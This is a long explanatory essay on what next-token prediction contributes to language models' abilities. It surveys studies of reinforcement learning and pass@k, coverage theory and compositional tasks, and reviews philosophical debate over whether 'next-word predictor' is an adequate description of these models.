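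The study also shows why a list of solved problems is hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose the problems itself and kept only those it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. Its estimates were useful for ranking the problems but badly wrong as probabilities. Results on problems selected this way cannot show what share of all open problems a model could solve. A single famous success cannot show this either, because failures on other open problems rarely make the news.

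Solving an open problem can show that a whole system generalises, but not that next-token prediction alone made this possible. The systems that solved such problems had gone through post-training, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and they used a great deal of computing power to produce long chains of reasoning. A base model with an equally low loss on unseen text might be unable to produce the same proof.

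### The comparison with people

Sutskever said in 2025 that models generalise much worse than people, which seems hard to reconcile with a model that solves research problems. His remark can mean either that a model needs far more experience than a person to learn something, or that what it has learned applies less well to cases unlike its training examples.

The case for the first meaning is strong. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would get through fewer than 900 million words in 20 years. Meta's model with 8 billion parameters learned from more than 10,000 times as much text, even if a token counts as only three quarters of a word. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since the model learned about many more subjects than anyone could study, and people also learn by seeing, acting and talking. They also start with brains shaped by evolution, whereas a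 network starts with random parameters. But these differences seem unlikely to explain a factor of 10,000.

The evidence on the second meaning is mixed. Models' trouble with rare ciphers, irrelevant clauses and unlikely answers supports Sutskever, because people who understand a method can usually apply it to an unfamiliar case, if slowly. But the best models of 2024 did as well on GSM1k as on the original test, o1 removed most of the gap between common and rare tasks, and by 2026 a model had solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve. How far models generalise therefore depends heavily on the task and on how developers trained them. A person who has learned to decode a shift of 13 can work out a shift of 12 without further practice. GPT-4 often could not, whereas o1, whose training went beyond prediction, could do it nearly as well as a shift of 13 when the hidden message was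 ordinary English.

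## What later training adds to a model trained on prediction

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason. In this kind of training, a model writes its own answers and learns from their scores, instead of learning to predict text that someone else wrote. This training may have created o1's skill with rare ciphers, or it may have drawn out a skill the base model already had.

### Learning from answers that pass a check

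Developers choose problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programming tasks with test cases. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Give the model a problem and let it write several answers, picking each token at random according to its own probabilities.
2. Score each answer 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Compare each score with the average score for that problem.
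4. Adjust the parameters so that answers scoring above the average become more probable and the others less probable.

These steps describe GRPO, the method used in most of the experiments below. The model never sees a worked solution, so it can learn only from successes it happens to produce. Suppose each answer has a 0.1% chance of being right and the model writes eight answers per problem. About 0.8% of problems will get at least one right answer, or about one problem in a batch of 128. On all the other problems, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them. A language model gives every token some probability above zero, so any answer is possible, but if a right answer turned up once in a billion attempts, the model would need about a million batches to produce one.

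### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure of what a model can occasionally do is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@1 is 0.1%. Its chance of solving the problem at least once is about 10% in 100 attempts (pass@100) and about 63% in 1,000 (pass@1000). So pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@k for a large k measures how many problems it can solve at least occasionally.

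Reinforcement learning can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. For example, a base model might solve each of 100 problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, but with 256 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve them all. If, after reinforcement learning, it solves 60 of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the other 40, its pass@1 rises to 54% and its pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 60%.

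A large k also rewards guessing. In the AIME, an American mathematics competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked such numbers at random would be right 0.1% of the time, so its pass@1000 would be 63%.

### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. For mathematics, they took Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. They compared each with a version trained by GRPO on GSM8K problems and competition problems from MATH.

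The trained versions solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each (k = 1). As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems at k = 128 than its trained version. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 steadily fell.

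Guessing does not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They found the same pattern in programming, where an answer has to pass a whole set of tests and lucky guesses are very unlikely. (The starting models for programming had already had some post-training, so that comparison says less about prediction alone.)

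The trained model's answers were also probable under the base model, with perplexity as low as that of the answers the base model was most likely to write itself. This suggests that training had mostly shifted probability towards solutions the base model was already likely to produce, though the comparison covered only two problems.

The base models' advantage at large k has little practical use unless someone can pick out the one right answer among hundreds, but it is evidence about where the ability came from. It also shows how much ability the training left unused. With each of six reinforcement learning methods, the trained model's pass@1 was still more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256.

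Distillation, in which a model learns to predict solutions written by a stronger model, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts k. Distillation uses the same objective as pretraining, so in this comparison further training on prediction, with better text, expanded the range of problems the model could solve.

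### Coverage

A base model's success when many answers are sampled (large k) depends on how much probability it gives to whole correct answers, and average loss per token is a poor measure of this. Even a small excess loss of 0.05 bits per token adds up to 10 bits over a 200-token answer, so the model typically gives the whole answer about a thousandth of the probability it should. Llama-2 70B must have had about five times as much excess loss per token. The lost probability may go to other wordings of the same solution, which would do no harm, or to wrong solutions.

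Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, replace the average with a quantity they call the coverage profile:

Cov_N = the probability that (true probability of an answer) / (model's probability for it) ≥ N

The answers are drawn from the source of the training text. The coverage profile measures failures, so lower is better. If an answer has a true probability of 10% and the model gives it 0.01%, the ratio of the two is 1,000. That answer counts as a failure at N = 100 but not at N = 2,000. The researchers prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws about N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. With a perfect checker, best-of-N succeeds exactly when pass@N does. The researchers think reinforcement learning also needs some form of coverage, but say that nobody knows the minimum it requires.

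The excess loss on a whole answer is the average of the logarithm of that ratio, so two models can have the same average even if their losses vary very differently across answers. One model might lose 10 bits on every answer. Another might predict 99% of answers almost perfectly and lose 1,000 bits on each of the rest. Both have an average excess of about 10 bits, but at N = 100 the first fails on every answer and the second on 1% of them. A model can therefore have good coverage without a low loss.

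It does give some guarantee. Chen and colleagues prove that

Cov_N ≤ excess loss on the whole answer, in nats / (ln N − 1)

An excess of 10 bits is 6.9 nats. At N = 1,000 the limit comes to 117%, which rules nothing out, since no probability exceeds 100%. For the formula to guarantee a failure rate of at most 10%, N would have to be over 10^30. Some models do fail nearly as often as the formula allows, so it can't be much improved. A loss that looks excellent per token may therefore guarantee almost nothing about long answers.

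In an experiment, coverage was far better than this limit suggests. Small transformers learned to find routes through networks of numbered points. In 94% of the training examples, only one route was possible. In another 5%, the right route depended on a complicated rule that the models failed to learn. When the researchers lengthened the routes from 8 intermediate points to 24, the excess loss grew in proportion to the length, but the coverage profile did not get worse, and best-of-N sampling succeeded. The excess loss came from the hard examples, where half the points on the route offered a choice of two, so guessing would add 4 bits of loss on the short routes and 12 on the long ones. Those examples stayed at 5% of the total, so the higher loss did not reflect how well the models did on the others.

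In a second experiment, the loss fell while coverage got worse. The training examples followed one rule 90% of the time and the opposite rule 10% of the time, and the model could not tell which rule applied. If it gives each rule's route a probability of 50%, its excess loss is 1 bit per problem, and it solves 99.6% of problems within eight attempts. If it learns to favour the common rule by 90 to 10, its excess loss drops to 0.47 bits, but it solves only 95.7% within eight attempts. In the actual experiment, coverage peaked partway through training, after which the loss kept falling while the model got worse at the rarer kind of problem. The version with the lowest loss was therefore a worse starting point for best-of-N sampling than an earlier version.

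Chen and colleagues also explain why next-token prediction usually gives good coverage anyway. When a model gives an answer less than a thousandth of its true probability, its loss on that answer is at least about 10 bits higher than it would be with the true probability, so a model that did this often could not have the lowest training loss. Coverage can still be good when loss is terrible. Suppose an answer has a true probability of 1 in 10,000 and never occurs among 1,000 training examples. A model that copies the observed frequencies gives it zero probability. The model's expected loss is infinite, but it fails to cover only one answer in 10,000. Their main theorem shows more generally that coverage can improve faster than loss as the training data grows and, unlike loss, need not get worse as answers get longer.

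The theorem assumes that some model of the chosen type matches the true probabilities exactly and that the training text contains good answers to the task. If only a tenth of the answers in the text are correct, a 1% failure of coverage can become a 10% failure on the task. The increase is much larger for subjects that people rarely write about. Nobody can compute the coverage profile for ordinary text, because it depends on the unknown true probabilities. Researchers have to use pass@k instead, which needs a set of problems and a way to check the answers.

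### Problems just beyond the training text

Yue and colleagues tested models trained on web text, which surely contained a lot of mathematics. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) generated all the text themselves, so they knew what it contained. They trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of word problems that took between 2 and 10 arithmetic operations to solve. Then they applied reinforcement learning with problems of various lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

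On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 on problems of that length and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved. The largest gain was 42%. Training on much easier or much harder problems did not reliably produce these gains.

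Zhang and colleagues conclude that each side of the dispute is right about different problems. Reinforcement learning makes the model more reliable on tasks that pretraining has covered. It also extends the range of problems the model can solve when pretraining has left room for improvement and the practice problems are at the edge of the model's ability. This is a plausible reading of the earlier results, but the experiments used an artificial world with one kind of problem, so they cannot confirm it for models trained on real text.

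Practice on shorter problems may explain the gain on the longest ones. Suppose a problem has ten steps and the model gets each one right 20% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in ten million attempts. But it will solve a two-step problem 4% of the time, which is often enough to learn from. If practice on short problems raises its success at each step to 90%, it will then solve 35% of the ten-step problems. Each update only made successful answers more probable, yet the model can now solve problems that the base model would not have solved in any feasible number of samples.

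Reinforcement learning still depended on what the model had seen in pretraining. In another experiment, most of the pretraining text contained problems set in one kind of situation, such as a zoo, and a small share contained only two-operation problems set in another, such as a school. Half of the problems used in reinforcement learning then came from the rarer setting. When that setting had made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining text, the model did not learn to solve its problems. At 1%, the model learned to solve those with up to 20 operations, with gains in pass@128 of up to 60%. Such a small share of the text would barely affect the average loss.

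### Reinforcement learning early in pretraining

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, asked how much training on prediction a model needs before reinforcement learning works. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, 20% of them mathematics, and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved along the way. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% for the copy saved after 4 billion tokens. For the copy saved after 10 billion, it worked as well as the standard procedure, in which the model learns first from written solutions and then from rewards.

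The earliest results, from 4 to 10 billion tokens, are less reliable. Depending on the random starting conditions, some runs did not improve at all, and the reported figures come from runs that did.

When Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, pass@1 and pass@32 both rose. When the model had first trained on written solutions, pass@32 rose during that stage and then fell slightly during reinforcement learning. They argue that the narrowing reported in earlier work comes from the stage of training on written solutions, not from reinforcement learning. This cannot fully explain the narrowing, because Yue and colleagues also found it in mathematics models that had skipped that stage.

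Thirty-two attempts per problem are also too few to show that a model has gained new abilities. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 1% to 5%, its pass@32 (the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds) rises from 28% to 81%, even though the base model would almost certainly have solved the problem within 1,000 attempts.

Reinforcement learning from the base model was less effective on the harder problems in MATH. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on the same text, started from higher scores but gained no more from reinforcement learning than the smaller one. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning to the smaller model's pretraining made the gain much larger. Since a bigger model trained on the same text would normally have a lower loss, the larger gain here came from practice in predicting relevant text rather than from better prediction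 in general. The base model's pass@k predicted its score after reinforcement learning fairly well.

### Knowing the steps without ever finding the solution

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested what happens when a model knows every step of a solution but never puts them together. The test used two operations on strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both kinds.

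Qu took three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and fine-tuned copies of each on different examples. All the copies then went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only completely correct solutions. The table gives pass@1 before and after the reinforcement learning.

| Examples seen before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
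| One operation, plus 300 combinations of both | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| Both operations separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, plus 100 combinations | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| Both operations, plus 300 combinations | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

Three models that had learned two operations separately carried out each almost perfectly, but none solved a single test problem combining them in 64 attempts. Two of the models learned nothing from reinforcement learning. The third, Gemma, was able to start learning because, despite its zero score on the test problems, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 attempts each. Training on a hundred examples of combined operations gave the other two models some successes to learn from.

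According to Qu, the effect of reinforcement learning depends on whether the starting model can carry out each step and whether it ever produces a complete solution. A model that does both mainly becomes more reliable. One that can carry out the steps but rarely combines them may learn to do so, if it succeeds often enough to earn a reward. One that lacks a step usually needs more examples first. This account fits the results, but Qu acknowledges that testing the steps separately has not yet been shown to improve the predictions. The models that saw the second operation only in combinations still failed to perform it alone, even though they used it correctly in full solutions.

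Qu also cites a 2025 study, *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, which compared ways to predict how well a model will perform after reinforcement learning. Models that scored higher after training on written solutions sometimes performed worse after reinforcement learning. Pass@k at large k and loss on held-out examples were much better predictors. Loss can therefore be a useful guide when the comparison is narrow enough, as one would expect from the studies that matched loss to the task.

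The dispute over whether later training adds new abilities has continued. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts the conclusion of Yue and colleagues.

### Dividing the credit

The stages of training do not contribute separate amounts that add up to a deployed system's problem-solving ability, so pretraining's share cannot be stated as a percentage. Qwen3-1.7B, after learning both operations and seeing 100 combinations, solved 6% of Qu's problems before reinforcement learning and 45% afterwards. Leaving out reinforcement learning would lower its score by 39 percentage points. Leaving out the 100 combinations would lower it by all 45, because reinforcement learning achieves nothing without them. The two drops add up to 84 points, nearly twice the model's actual score.

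The boundary between the stages has also become hard to draw. Many developers now add a stage called mid-training, in which the model still predicts tokens, but on text chosen to prepare it for reinforcement learning. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, splitting a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning gave results 10.8% better on the hardest problems than using it all for reinforcement learning. They also report that Qwen models respond to reinforcement learning far better than Llama models, and that several researchers attribute this to mid-training. If those researchers are right, some of what Yue and colleagues found in Qwen's base models came from predicting carefully selected solutions rather than general web text.

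The experiments support a rough division between what pretraining and reinforcement learning contribute. Pretraining supplies most of the component skills and, on familiar kinds of problem, complete solutions that the model finds only some of the time. Reinforcement learning makes the model find those solutions reliably. On problems near the limit of the model's ability, it can also teach the model to build longer solutions that the base model would almost never produce. If the goal is a right answer on the first attempt, it is reasonable to credit the later training with most of the improvement, even when the base model could have found the answer in a thousand attempts.

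It is unknown how far this holds for the strongest deployed systems, including those that have solved open mathematics problems. The models in these experiments had between 100 million and 32 billion parameters, and Bansal and colleagues say that their results still need testing at the largest scale. Long proofs make the question harder to answer. If a proof takes 10,000 tokens and the base model's loss is just 0.01 bits too high on each, the probability it gives the whole proof is about 10^30 times too low. Nobody could draw enough samples to tell whether the base model was able to write it.

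Held-out loss also cannot show how much of a model's problem-solving ability comes from pretraining and how much from later training. It measures how well the base model predicts text on average, but the result of later training also depends on whether the model ever produces whole solutions and which problems developers choose for practice. To measure what later training added, researchers would need the base model, the versions saved after each later stage, and a set of new problems. They would then need to compare pass@k over a wide range of k and read enough of the successful solutions to rule out lucky guesses.

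## Whether "next-word predictor" is an adequate description

Critics often say that language models are only next-word predictors and therefore cannot reason or understand. The phrase can describe how developers trained a model, how the model outputs text, or what it calculates before producing each word. People who use the phrase in arguments often draw conclusions about the calculation from facts about the training or the output.

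### Training, output and calculation

"Next-word predictor" describes how base models are trained, but it is incomplete for assistants because it leaves out post-training. Training on prediction rewards a model for matching what people write, whether or not it is true. Suppose that 90% of web pages of a certain kind name Canberra as the capital of Australia and 10% name Sydney, with nothing else to tell the pages apart. A base model gets the lowest loss on these pages by giving Sydney a probability of 10%, even if it has learned from other text that Sydney is wrong. But this training objective does not rule out reasoning, because working out an answer may be the best way to predict it.

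As a description of output, the phrase is accurate for assistants too. The model gives every possible next token a probability, a program picks one, and the model then receives the text with that token added. As *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* explains, this form rules out very little. By the chain rule of probability,

P(whole text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

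so for any source of text, including a great mathematician's proofs, some next-token predictor would write exactly the same text with the same probabilities. Writing one token at a time also doesn't mean looking only one token ahead. A program that writes the product of 48 and 27 from left to right has to work out that it is at least 1,000 before it can write the first digit of 1,296.

Producing text one token at a time does impose some limits. A transformer can do only a limited amount of computation before each token, and it cannot take a token back, although it can write a correction afterwards. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* cites theoretical results showing that transformers can compute more when they write out intermediate steps before their answer, which helps with the first limit.

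"Next-word predictor" describes what the result of a model's calculation is for, but not how the model gets it. A table of strings and Claude 3.5 Haiku are both next-token predictors, but the table looks up what came before, while Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts a line break by comparing a count of characters with the usual length of a line. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model pretrained to predict tokens does nothing else and so cannot reason.

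Studying trained models has settled a question about grammar that the training objective left open. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys", not the nearer noun, "cabinet". Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which models learned only from text where the subject was right next to its verb. Agreeing with the nearest noun would have worked on that text, but the models also got the verb right in new sentences where many words separated the subject from the verb.

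### The deflationary case

The best-known theoretical argument against understanding in language models concerns what their training data lacks rather than how simple their objective is. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a model trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn what the language means. *Climbing towards NLU* defines meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what its author intends to communicate. The training text contains the language but not the intentions, so a model is trained on only one side of the relation. Similarly, someone who had only books without pictures in an unknown language might learn which symbols tend to follow which, and even write passable pages, without ever finding out which symbol means rain.

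The argument is strong if meaning has to connect words with something outside language, but weaker if much of a word's meaning consists of how it is used alongside other words, as distributional semantics holds. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, suspect that much of the dispute depends on how convincing one finds distributional semantics.

Even if Bender and Koller are right, models could still succeed at mathematics and programming. A program can check a proof without information about what the symbols refer to, so a system that had learned only form could still produce correct proofs. Their argument also covers only systems trained solely to predict text. Many current systems have also learned from images, human ratings and the results of running code, though a critic could reply that these are just more data without an author's intentions.

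*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the deflationary view its most famous phrase, but it covers much more than whether models understand language. It recommends weighing environmental and financial costs, choosing training data carefully, checking plans against goals and values before development, and exploring alternatives to ever larger models. In one passage, the paper claims that a model writes without intending to communicate and without modelling the world or its reader's thoughts, because it did not learn by sharing thoughts with a listener.

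This passage makes several claims, and some could be true even if others are false. A base model plausibly has no communicative intent. Experiments can test whether a network contains a model of the world. Othello-GPT was trained only on lists of moves, yet it developed a representation of the board that affected its predictions. Othello is far simpler than the real world, and the networks trained on Manhattan taxi routes learned a badly flawed map. Still, the Othello result shows that training a network only to predict does not rule out such a model.

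Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, offers a deflationary view that does not depend on the training objective. According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she regards AI as an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and she argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring it. In the abstract of her 2025 talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, she says AI systems have beaten people on many tests of humanlike abilities but still struggle in unhumanlike ways with real tasks that need those abilities. She thinks this gap exists partly because AI researchers neglect the experimental methods that psychologists use with babies and animals.

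The *Quanta* interview also mentions Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, as an old warning about such tests. He was watching his trainer for unintended signs of when to stop, and he got the answers wrong when the trainer was absent.

On the other side, a 2026 article summarised in Daily Nous's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* argues that current language models already have general intelligence, and that we credit people with it on much weaker evidence. The second claim is true, but we know from long experience that someone who passes a chemistry exam can usually do other things that need the same knowledge. A model may have reached the same answers in another way, so its marks are a poorer guide to what else it can do. Mitchell's objection is therefore a good reason to test models more widely, however developers trained them. But it doesn't settle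 whether models reason, and it gives no reason to doubt that they solved the problems they did.

### Shanahan's clarification

Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Imperial College London, wrote in an earlier paper that many tasks requiring human intelligence can be "reduced to next-token prediction" with a good enough model. Readers took him to mean that models are nothing more than predictors. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he says he does not hold that view and should have written "cast as" instead of "reduced to".

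The difference between "cast as" and "reduced to" matters because "reduced to" suggests that the task has turned out to be something simpler. Casting a task as next-token prediction only means presenting it so that the right continuation is a right answer. Anyone can cast factoring as prediction by writing a large number followed by "is the product of", but the factoring is as hard as before.

For Shanahan, whether it is appropriate to use words such as "belief" depends on the system. A bare language model only returns probabilities until someone builds it into a larger program. He accepts talk of the knowledge encoded in it but finds talk of its beliefs misleading, because belief is closely connected with behaviour. A chatbot does behave, so it is natural to say loosely that it "thinks" something, but a simple chatbot cannot check whether a particular pot is full of water and then change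 its answer. Less caution is needed as developers add images, web searches, the ability to run code, and finally a robot's camera and limbs. On this account, the same predictor can be part of systems that deserve different descriptions.

### What the replies establish

A common reply compares training with evolution. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander points out that evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but people don't solve mathematics problems by thinking about sex. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) joke that by the same reasoning people would be "just next-child producers". The comparison shows that a simple objective can produce a complicated system, but not that it has done so in any given case. Evolution also produced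 much simpler organisms, such as mushrooms.

Hussain and colleagues accept this limit. They make no positive case for cognition in language models, and they exempt Bender and Koller from their criticism because those two specify what models lack. Alexander goes further, saying that the brain also learns by predicting its next sensory input and that a language model's internal calculation probably amounts to a model of the world like our own. The first claim is a theory in neuroscience, and the comparison with evolution does not depend on it. The second needs evidence from inside trained networks. Alexander mentions the mechanism for line breaks, which shows that prediction can produce an elaborate calculation, but only for one narrow skill.

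Grzankowski, Downes and Forber argue that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once children were playing with it and the manufacturer had added colours and moulds. By contrast, many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but the company designed it to displace water and seems never to have changed the basic product to make it lubricate better. They compare assistants with Play-Doh because developers have trained these models further to answer questions and give advice.

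This is a good objection to calling an assistant "just" a next-token predictor, but by the same standard a base model is still a next-token predictor, however many problems it can solve. We also can't infer from a change of function how something works inside. Someone could train a table of canned replies to please its users, and it would have the function of pleasing them without understanding anything.

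Grzankowski, Downes and Forber also imagine two models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain why only one of them is good at describing how to whisk an egg. But a deflationist can add that the two models learned from different text. The example shows that the description is incomplete, which is consistent with the studies in which changing the training text changed what models could do at a given loss. It does not show that either model understands baseball or baking, and the paper deliberately leaves that question open.

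*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of using a model's training or mechanism to argue against attributing mental states to it. Some critics say that the training explains the model's output without them. If a model has read thousands of descriptions of pain, for example, we can explain why it writes that it feels pain without supposing that it does. Others say that the training or mechanism rules out mental states altogether, for instance because understanding language requires having taken part in real conversation.

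The argument from superfluity works only if the two explanations compete and the one without mental states is better. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues doubt that they usually compete. We can explain a person's action both by the firing of neurons and by what the person wanted, and most people accept both explanations. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, so training on prediction includes training on arithmetic. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues accept that the explanations plausibly compete when a model reports conscious experience, and they recommend more caution about consciousness than about knowledge or belief.

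They also say that "it predicts the next token" is a poor explanation because it fits any output. If a model passes a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs, someone who credits it with that ability can at least predict that it will pass related tests. Their objection holds for the bare phrase, but McCoy and colleagues used a fuller version to predict that GPT-4 would decode a cipher better when the hidden message was likely text. Someone who said that GPT-4 simply understood the cipher would have expected no difference. An explanation in terms of mental states is better only when its predictions come true.

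Arguments from exclusion are harder to test because they usually depend on a definition. If real understanding by definition requires a certain history, no performance can prove that a model has it, but a model could also perform equally well without it. Hussain and colleagues similarly criticize the view that cognition is human by definition, calling that view logically valid but unproductive.

### Errors that add up

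A different objection concerns what happens when a predictor writes a long answer. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, is among those who have argued that small errors must accumulate. If each token has a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that an answer of n tokens contains no errors is

(1 − ε)^n

If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has a 13% chance of containing no errors. For a 10,000-token answer, the chance is about 10^(−44).

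The calculation is correct, but it assumes that every token has only one right value and that no mistake can be repaired. These assumptions rarely hold. Most sentences can continue in several acceptable ways, and reasoning models reach correct answers after thousands of tokens, so either they make mistakes far less often than once in a hundred tokens or they recover from most of them. Repeated attempts also help when a program can check the answers, since even a 13% success rate gives about a 94% chance of at least one correct answer in 20 independent attempts.

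In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan ask whether training might fail to produce an accurate next-token predictor in the first place. This is a more basic criticism than the argument about accumulating errors, which assumes that the model has learned to predict each next token accurately. Such a model may already have found a good plan and only have trouble carrying it out, which checking and backtracking can help with.

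### A path that is easy to find backwards

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested this on a simple puzzle. Several separate paths lead away from a central point, like the arms of a star. The network receives a shuffled list of links, a starting point at the centre and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out that path.

Suppose the start is 7 and the goal is 83, and the links are

58→12, 7→44, 9→83, 7→31, 44→9, 31→58

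The answer is 7, 44, 9, 83. It is easy to find by working backwards, since only 9 leads to 83, only 44 leads to 9, and only 7 leads to 44. But the network has to write the path forwards, so it must choose between 44 and 31 before it writes the rest. To choose correctly, it must already have traced the path back from the goal.

During ordinary training, a network predicts each token from all the correct earlier tokens, a method called teacher forcing. In this puzzle, those tokens reveal most of the answer. When the network has to predict the 9, its input already includes the 44, so it only needs to find the link that begins with 44. It can find the 83 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat.

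The shortcut makes the first step harder to learn. Once the network can copy the later steps from the list, predicting them no longer trains it to trace the path backwards. It has to learn the whole backward method from its success or failure on a single token. If each of five steps had ten candidate operations, there would be 100,000 combinations, and under the paper's assumptions a combination with even one wrong operation would produce no signal that it was close.

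The researchers trained transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba on up to 200,000 puzzles, until the networks got every training answer right. The researchers then tested the networks on new puzzles of exactly the same shape, with different numbers. They did no better than picking a path at random, solving about half the puzzles with two paths and a fifth of those with five. Some networks trained for up to 500 passes through the data, in case they were slow to generalise.

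To check that the shortcut was responsible, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the trained networks a randomly chosen first step. In nearly every case the networks followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

Average token accuracy would hardly reveal the problem. With five paths and five tokens in each answer, a network that guesses the first step and looks up the rest will predict 84% of the tokens correctly when it can see the true earlier tokens, but it will solve only 20% of the puzzles. Training on more puzzles of the same kind would not remove the shortcut, because it works equally well on all of them.

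One fix was to hide the answer during training by replacing the earlier answer tokens with copies of a meaningless placeholder, so the network had to predict the whole path from the list of links. This was usually too hard, and the networks failed to learn even the training puzzles. On some of the easier graphs, though, they learned the task and solved new puzzles as well. In one case the researchers followed closely, the network learned the later steps before the earlier ones, which suggests it was working backwards from the goal.

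The other repair was to write the answer in reverse, from the goal to the start, which made the task easy enough that even networks without pretraining could solve it. Reversed training is still next-token prediction with teacher forcing, so prediction does not make the puzzle unlearnable on its own. The difficulty comes from combining next-token prediction with text that gives the result of a search before its steps.

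Ordinary text sometimes presents a choice before the reasoning that led to it. A mathematical proof may begin by setting a quantity to ε/3, which the author found by working backwards from the last line. A model can learn to follow the rest of such a proof without learning how to choose the ε/3. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that stories have the same problem, because an author may need to know the backstory before writing the conflict it will resolve, but they have not tested this. Text that shows the working first should avoid the problem, and they cite theoretical results in which multi-step tasks become learnable when the training text includes each step.

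The failure is not universal, since Haiku, a post-trained model, can prepare a rhyming word well before writing it. But rhyming offers no shortcut as complete as the one in the star puzzle, because the earlier words of a line do not determine the later ones.

Cao and Vempala's theorem about long passages is consistent with the failure. A simple test can check whether a path ends at the goal, so a network with the lowest possible loss would have to pass that test, but ordinary training had not found such a network. The star experiments show how training a model to predict text can fail to teach it a skill. They used small models and GPT-2, so they provide little evidence about how often this happens in the largest systems.

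### Familiar answers and outside tools

The description is most useful for predicting mistakes. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who is to operate on the boy says, "That boy is my son." The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues report that models went on giving this answer when people changed the riddle so that it was the mother who had died. Anyone who remembered that the models had learned to continue familiar text might have expected this. The researchers warn against concluding that the models could not reason, because people make a similar mistake when someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. (It was Noah's ark.)

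Another familiar failure comes from how text is split into tokens, not from prediction. Models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry", which a model may receive as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry". The researchers compare this to a problem of perception, since the model does not receive the individual letters.

"Next-word predictor" is least informative as a description of a system that combines a post-trained model with other programs. Even choosing each token requires a program outside the bare model. If a model gives Canberra a probability of 90% and Sydney 10%, a program that always picks the most likely token will never write Sydney, while one that samples according to these probabilities will write it 10% of the time. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, therefore distinguishes what a model has learned from the answers that a way of sampling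 produces.

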